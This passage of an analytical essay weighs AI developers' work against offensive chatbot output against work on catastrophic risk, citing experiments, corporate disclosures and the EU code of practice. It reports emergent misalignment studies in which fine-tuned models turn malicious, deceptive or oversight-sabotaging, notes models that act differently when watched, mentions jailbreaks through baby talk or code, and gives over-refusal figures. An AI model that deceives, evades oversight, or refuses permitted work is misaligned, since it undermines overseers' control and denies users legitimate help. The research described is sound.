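The most important figure in the table is the hardest to know. A company can count how many slurs a new filter blocks, but nobody can observe a one-in-a-million change in the probability of a takeover. Managers who like measurable results may therefore favor the filter for a bad reason. Bostrom similarly warns that money for studying existential risk might drift toward minor risks that familiar methods can handle. But people who work on preventing catastrophe can claim almost any effect for their projects with little fear of contradiction.

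Totals also don't show who benefits. If the 500,000 insults prevented each year would all have been aimed at a minority of 50 million people, each member would receive, on average, one fewer every hundred years. The catastrophe project lowers each person's yearly risk of death by one in eight billion. A self-interested member of the minority would therefore choose the project on insults unless an insult was less bad than a one-in-80-million chance of dying. Everyone else would gain only from the catastrophe project, so if people voted in their own interest, the minority would be outvoted.

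These figures also limit the argument from accumulation. Even if all million cases fell on the same minority, a typical member would encounter one every 50 years. At that rate, chatbots could add to the contempt that someone already faces, but they couldn't by themselves make contempt a regular part of that person's life, whereas a chatbot that put mild stereotypes into every tenth story could.

### Why a lesser wrong can still be forbidden

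Even if catastrophe is always the most serious harm, it doesn't follow that developers may demean people. Saving lives matters more than courtesy, but a hospital's receptionists still may not greet patients with racial slurs. Almost every wrong, including fraud, assault and a single murder, is less serious than a million deaths, but that doesn't make it permissible.

American law often treats harm in this way. Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, notes that many environmental, health and safety rules demand more precaution than cost-benefit analysis would justify. He defends them by arguing that avoiding harm has priority over providing benefits, because serious physical harm prevents people from living normal lives and pursuing their own aims. This reasoning applies better to a chatbot that keeps people out of work than to one that is merely rude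 to them.

The case of the slur that would save millions of lives shows that the duty not to demean people can't be absolute. Norcross makes a similar point about killing. If killing one person were always worse than letting others die, killing one person would be worse than letting everyone die, including that person. But such emergencies are rare, and the duty can still hold in ordinary cases.

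A better objection is that duties compete when resources are short. The receptionist can simply stop using slurs, but a developer can't keep its model from ever demeaning anyone just by deciding to. It needs testers, data and computing power, and the people doing this work could be working on other problems. Its duty is therefore to take reasonable care, and how much care is reasonable depends partly on what else needs doing. If a company has only one team to deal with two dangers, it has to rank the dangers.

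This is a good reply about the few demeaning outputs that remain after a serious effort to prevent them, but not about faults the company introduced. Leaving out an instruction not to fear offending people takes no time away from work on preventing biological weapons. The company may also have caused its own shortage of resources for safety work. If a restaurant can afford either clean kitchens or fire exits, it must stay closed until it can afford both. Similarly, a developer can delay a release or switch off a feature, as xAI did with Grok's replies.

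A developer might answer that delay can also do harm, because a more careless rival could take its customers and the revenue that funds its work on catastrophic risks. That would be a serious reason if it were true, but the developer is not the best judge of whether it is, because it has a product to sell.

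## Whether work on offensive output competes with work on catastrophe

Even if catastrophe matters far more than insults, that affects what companies and governments should do only where attention to one reduces attention to the other. A parent who thinks a house fire is far worse than a cold can buy both a smoke alarm and cough syrup. Work on offensive output and work on catastrophe could compete for public attention, developers' time, or space in the rules.

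### Public attention

Some of the most prominent complaints about distraction are that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords took a similar view, calling fears for human existence exaggerated and saying they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. Its examples of near-term security risks were cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation, terrorist content and disinformation, so it was not asking for more attention to insults.

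In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this complaint. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The first experiment then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The second asked mainly how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how significant their impact would be, and the third asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

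The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. But they did not lower ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, and in the first study they raised those ratings by 0.18 points.

One result was weak evidence of distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third study, which was larger, found no such drop.

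These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss present harms. They are weaker evidence about competition, because participants could rate every risk highly, whereas a newspaper's front page and a parliament's calendar have limited room. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the Zurich result concerns individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

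Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but rated their impact, if they happened, about equally. People who put catastrophe first could take this as a sign that the public doesn't grasp how much worse extinction would be than biased decisions or lost jobs. The scale may partly explain the similar ratings, since someone who gives job losses an eight can rate extinction only two points higher.

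To show that alarm about offensive output does harm, one would need evidence that stories about insults make people care less about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi didn't test this, although one of their groups read only about immediate harms and their data are public. Even that group read about AI's social harms in general rather than offensive output in particular. A better experiment would show some people headlines about a chatbot's slurs and then ask everyone to divide a fixed budget among several AI risks.

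*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for statements acknowledging any of the 24 risks that experts rated in the Delphi study. The 100 largest companies included 13 developers of general-purpose AI, such as Alphabet and Meta. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human goals or values. Across the 100 companies, there was no correlation between how severe experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it.

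This looks like what critics of the public's priorities fear, but it has other explanations. For example, a bank can already be sued for discriminatory lending, but not for an AI takeover that hasn't happened. The companies did not neglect catastrophe altogether, since 35 of the 100 acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks, the second most common risk after discrimination (41). Only nine mentioned toxic content, the category that includes hate speech. So even if concern about discrimination crowds out concern about misalignment, concern about insults is probably not the main cause.

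The developers also acknowledged 8.1 risks on average, compared with 2.9 for all 100 companies. Companies that talk about one AI risk therefore seem to talk about others too, though this may only show that developers have more to say about AI. The study measured what companies disclose, which may differ from what they work on. It left out OpenAI and Anthropic because they were not publicly traded.

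### One training process for both aims

Within a company, work on offensive output and work on catastrophe use many of the same methods. Developers provoke bad replies and train the model away from them in the same way whether the prompt asks for a joke about women drivers or for help with growing anthrax. The test questions and scoring rules differ, and so do the people who write them. A microbiologist is no better than anyone else at recognizing a slur against graduates of regional Korean universities, so moving microbiologists to that work would have no benefit. The two kinds of work are more likely to compete for computing power, engineers and managers' time.

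The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued in December 2022 that the failure to prevent offensive output was also a reason to worry about catastrophe. ChatGPT was new, and journalists and users were competing to make it say something racist. Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that it didn't matter whether one found the effort to stop this vitally important or embarrassing. He wrote that OpenAI clearly wanted to stop it, had assigned some of the smartest people in the world to the problem, and had failed. People got around the training by writing their requests in baby talk or computer code. If the leading companies could not make a chatbot do what they wanted when the stakes were low, he thought, they could not be trusted to control a more powerful system.

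Alexander thought OpenAI would probably solve its public relations problem by collecting offensive outputs and training them away one after another. He cited Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that had tried to stop a story-writing model from including violence and needed about 6,000 corrected examples to halve the failure rate. Repeating this might make failures rare without eliminating them, which is good enough for slurs but not for a system that could do terrible damage by failing once. A sufficiently intelligent system might also behave well while people were watching and badly afterward. He concluded that people who wanted less racist AI and people who feared being killed by AI should "get on the same side right away".

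His forecast has held up fairly well. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5, potential harassment was rare in ordinary replies but still common in the hard cases.

If a company can't stop its chatbot from insulting people, that is a reason to doubt its control over the model. But success with insults is a poor reason for confidence, because people can recognize an insult, and training by human feedback depends on this ability. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of catastrophe, quotes OpenAI's 2023 admission that humans "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". A method that works well on slurs can therefore fail on such systems, which are the danger that worries MIRI most.

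Offensive output doesn't always show that a developer has weak control over its model. By xAI's account, Grok praised Hitler in July 2025 because it followed the company's instructions too faithfully. That episode is better evidence that xAI was careless than that it couldn't control the model. Such carelessness is also worrying in a company that builds powerful systems, but fixing it requires better management rather than scientific progress.

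### Emergent misalignment

Some experiments suggest a closer link between hateful talk and dangerous behavior. In 2025 Betley and colleagues further trained a well-behaved model on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The examples had nothing to do with politics or violence, but when people asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

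Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a computer security course. The broad misbehavior then largely disappeared. This suggests that the earlier model had learned to act like someone who would slip bad code to an unsuspecting user, and who would behave badly in other ways too, rather than learning malice from the code itself.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI also found the same effect when they trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice about one subject at a time, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked how to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Training on subtly wrong advice led to slightly more of this behavior than training on blatantly wrong advice.

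Wang and colleagues then used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into about two million recurring patterns, and searched for those that became more active after the bad training. They narrowed these down to the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehavior and named the most powerful one the "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the badly trained models behave better.

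Others have since reproduced much of this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking a small set of such patterns during training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and that adding them to a model with no bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models and found that bad training strengthened patterns connected with sarcasm, deception and manipulation. When they strengthened single patterns directly, well-behaved models gave misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. These rates come from different models and tests, so they can't be compared directly.

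Vetter and colleagues traced the patterns to web pages about villains and domination. But training models on those pages did not reliably make them misbehave, whereas training them on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. So training a model on text about contempt doesn't necessarily make its answers contemptuous. Whether training rewards contemptuous answers may matter more.

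Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that bad training also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart, and tests this on four models, including GPT-4.1 and a version of Qwen3.5. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment varies from question to question.

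If hostility and sabotage can have the same internal cause, people who worry about catastrophe have a reason to investigate when a model suddenly turns abusive, because the abuse may be a symptom of something worse. However, Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. These experiments were not about insults, and a chatbot that assumed every nurse was a woman would not count as misaligned under that definition.

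The findings also don't show that teaching a model courtesy makes it safer. In the nearest evidence, Wang and colleagues compared normal models with versions that had no training to refuse harmful requests. The versions without this safety training became much more misaligned than the normal models when both were rewarded for bad advice, but safety training made no meaningful difference when both were trained directly on examples of bad advice. The safety training covered many kinds of harmful requests, so this is at best a hint about courtesy.

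### Polite models and needless refusals

A model can be dangerous without being abusive. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage human oversight, but not generally malicious. Testing only for abuse would have missed these changes.

Asking a model about itself doesn't reliably reveal whether it is misaligned. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) gave one model six kinds of bad training, such as training on risky financial advice. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but described themselves as well-behaved AI systems.

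Repairs may mislead people too. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misbehavior that training on insecure code had caused. The repair may have removed the fault, but if it removed only the symptoms that testers look for, a developer might release a model that it would otherwise have held back. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) warned that brief interactions with a model are often misleading, and a pleasant manner probably makes this worse. This is perhaps the best argument that work on offensive output can harm work on catastrophe, since it could make people feel safe even if it took no engineers away from the other work.

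Efforts to prevent offensive output also make chatbots refuse harmless requests. In Alexander's example, ChatGPT wouldn't truthfully answer whether men are taller than women on average, apparently because the question sounded sexist. Researchers now test for this tendency, called over-refusal, with safe requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen program. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses two such tests, with 962 and 214 prompts, and counts evasive answers as refusals.

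Needless refusals can make it harder to combat offensive output. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) gave models personas from different social groups and tested them on tasks that included judging politeness and offensiveness. Qwen1.5-32B wrongly refused 17.3% of the time when judging offensiveness, but only 0.15% of the time when judging whether one sentence follows from another. Moderators can't use a model to find insults if it refuses to assess them. Newer Qwen and Llama models refused much less often, so the problem is not inevitable, but newer Gemma models refused more often than the earliest ones.

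Precautions against catastrophe can make chatbots less useful than rules against offensive output do. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested several models on prompts about biological research. Claude Opus 4.7 refused the prompts that the researchers had classed as benign 92% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them 42% of the time. These figures come from only 12 prompts, each repeated five times. The refusals presumably result from safeguards against biological weapons, and they may be worth it if those safeguards prevent an epidemic. But someone who objects to rules about slurs because they make chatbots less useful should object at least as much to these safeguards.

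### Discrimination in the European code of practice

Competition is more plausible when governments write rules, because they have limited time and limited goodwill from the companies that must follow them. The drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a well-documented case. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the code is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted it in several rounds between late 2024 and July 2025.

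Critics of the first draft thought it gave discrimination too little space. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, complained in its submission (CDT 2024) that the draft favored "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over well-evidenced risks to fundamental rights. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" as one of five risks that every company signing the code would have to assess. The other four were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human oversight.

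This draft would still not have covered most insults. Its examples of discrimination were automated decisions that treat many people illegally and models that pass discriminatory patterns on to other products. It excluded lawful expression and deliberate misuse. A chatbot that told job applicants their countrymen never learn grammar probably would not have been covered, unless the remark broke some other law. The argument that followed was therefore mostly about allocative harm.

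In March 2025 the third draft moved discrimination to a list of optional risks, leaving four compulsory ones, as Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* reported. Civil society organizations and researchers, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19, protested in an open letter to the European Commission, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They objected that companies would now choose which of the optional risks to look for, and that outside evaluators would examine only those the companies had chosen.

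The letter responds to three arguments for the change. One was that the code should be easy to comply with and should therefore resemble the safety frameworks companies already had. The signatories replied that only one of those frameworks seriously addressed human rights, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias. This is a good reply, because a rule that requires only what companies already do changes little.

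Another argument was that discrimination arises when someone builds a model into a product, such as a program for sorting job applications, so the product's maker should deal with it. The signatories answered that bias also comes from how developers train the model, and that the AI Act gives developers duties too. Both sides have a point, since an employer can test its hiring program for bias but can't retrain the model behind it. Leaving discrimination to product makers also depends on the rules for their products being in force. Saeri and colleagues note that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, which include many programs for hiring and lending, until December 2027 or later.

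The remaining argument was about the law's wording. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The drafters took this to mean that advanced capabilities must cause the risk. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) calls this reading too narrow, since the Act's preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. According to the letter, representatives of the lawmakers who negotiated the Act had also rejected the reading.

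Slurs and stereotypes hardly fit the criterion as the drafters read it, because weaker models produce them at least as readily as stronger ones. In OpenAI's test with men's and women's names, the oldest model stereotyped users most. The drafters' criterion concerns where a risk comes from, so even a severe harm can fail to meet it. Leaving discrimination off the compulsory list therefore doesn't mean the drafters thought it trivial.

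The final code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, keeps the four compulsory risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies must also list other risks their models might pose, drawing on examples that include discrimination and hateful content. They then decide which of these count as systemic. Their considerations include whether the harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse, which favors including catastrophic risks, and whether the risk grows with the number of people a model reaches, which favors including demeaning output. Companies must define measurable levels of danger in advance for the four compulsory risks, but they may use different criteria for other risks if such levels are unsuitable.

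The drafters acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. They also urged the Commission to hire many more people and supported a proposal for 100 staff in its AI safety unit and 200 for the AI Act as a whole. With so few staff currently, the time an official spends on one company's report about hateful content reduces the time available for another company's report about weapons.

The letter's signatories suspected a different trade-off, fearing that the drafters were under heavy pressure to shorten the code so that more companies would sign it. If so, the two kinds of work competed for the companies' consent. A company that signs also accepts duties about weapons and loss of control, so a shorter code signed by more companies might protect people from catastrophe better than a longer one signed by fewer. But this argument would rest on the companies' bargaining power, and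 it would equally support dropping any duty they disliked, including those about loss of control.

### A minimum standard with a separate priority

One way to respect both concerns is to set a minimum standard for respectful output and give catastrophe prevention priority for the remaining resources. The standard would require a developer to keep unrequested demeaning replies below a published rate, repair faults that its own instructions introduced, and give people a way to complain. Once it had met the standard, it could assign its next engineer to reducing the risk from biological weapons without having to justify leaving some insults unfixed.

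The case for moving people to work on catastrophe gets stronger as the easy fixes to offensive output get done. A minimum standard for offensive output would fit that pattern and would also protect work on catastrophe from scandals. The two probably compete most in the week after a chatbot praises Hitler, when managers want every available engineer on the problem. A company with a separate team and budget for each would have less reason to take staff or money from one for the other.

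Regulators could apply the same idea to reporting. Saeri and colleagues propose that all large companies report on a small common set of AI risks, plus any that their industry is especially vulnerable to or that their role makes them responsible for. They don't propose a standard for insults, but their scheme could include one. It would require chatbot developers, but not mining companies, to report how often their models demean people.

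The minimum standard would also need to limit needless refusals, because refusing to answer is the easiest way to avoid insulting anyone. A company could report the rates of insults and needless refusals from the same set of conversations. If the standard covered only unrequested offensive output, a novelist could still get a villain's dialogue, and regulators would not have to decide which requested jokes are acceptable. But it would not cover cases such as the Hillsborough posts, where users asked for abuse that hurt other people, so public posts would need a further rule.

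A serious breach could also prompt a search for a deeper fault. If a model turned abusive after a change to its instructions, the company could just correct them. If it turned abusive after new training, engineers could check whether patterns like the toxic persona had become more active. Wang and colleagues suggest such checks as an early warning, and found that they could sometimes detect a problem from the pattern before it appeared in the model's answers. In these cases, work on offensive output would directly help the people most worried about catastrophe.

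Setting a minimum standard still requires judging how bad an insult is, because someone has to choose the permitted rate. With ten billion replies a month, a limit of one demeaning reply in 100,000 would allow 100,000 of them, and a limit of one in a million would allow 10,000. Whether the stricter limit is worth the extra resources depends on the same value judgment that divides the two sides, but they would be arguing about a much narrower range. Someone who puts catastrophe first can accept a standard that prevents most insults if it takes few resources, and preventing the last few may have to wait, which someone who cares most about dignity can accept.
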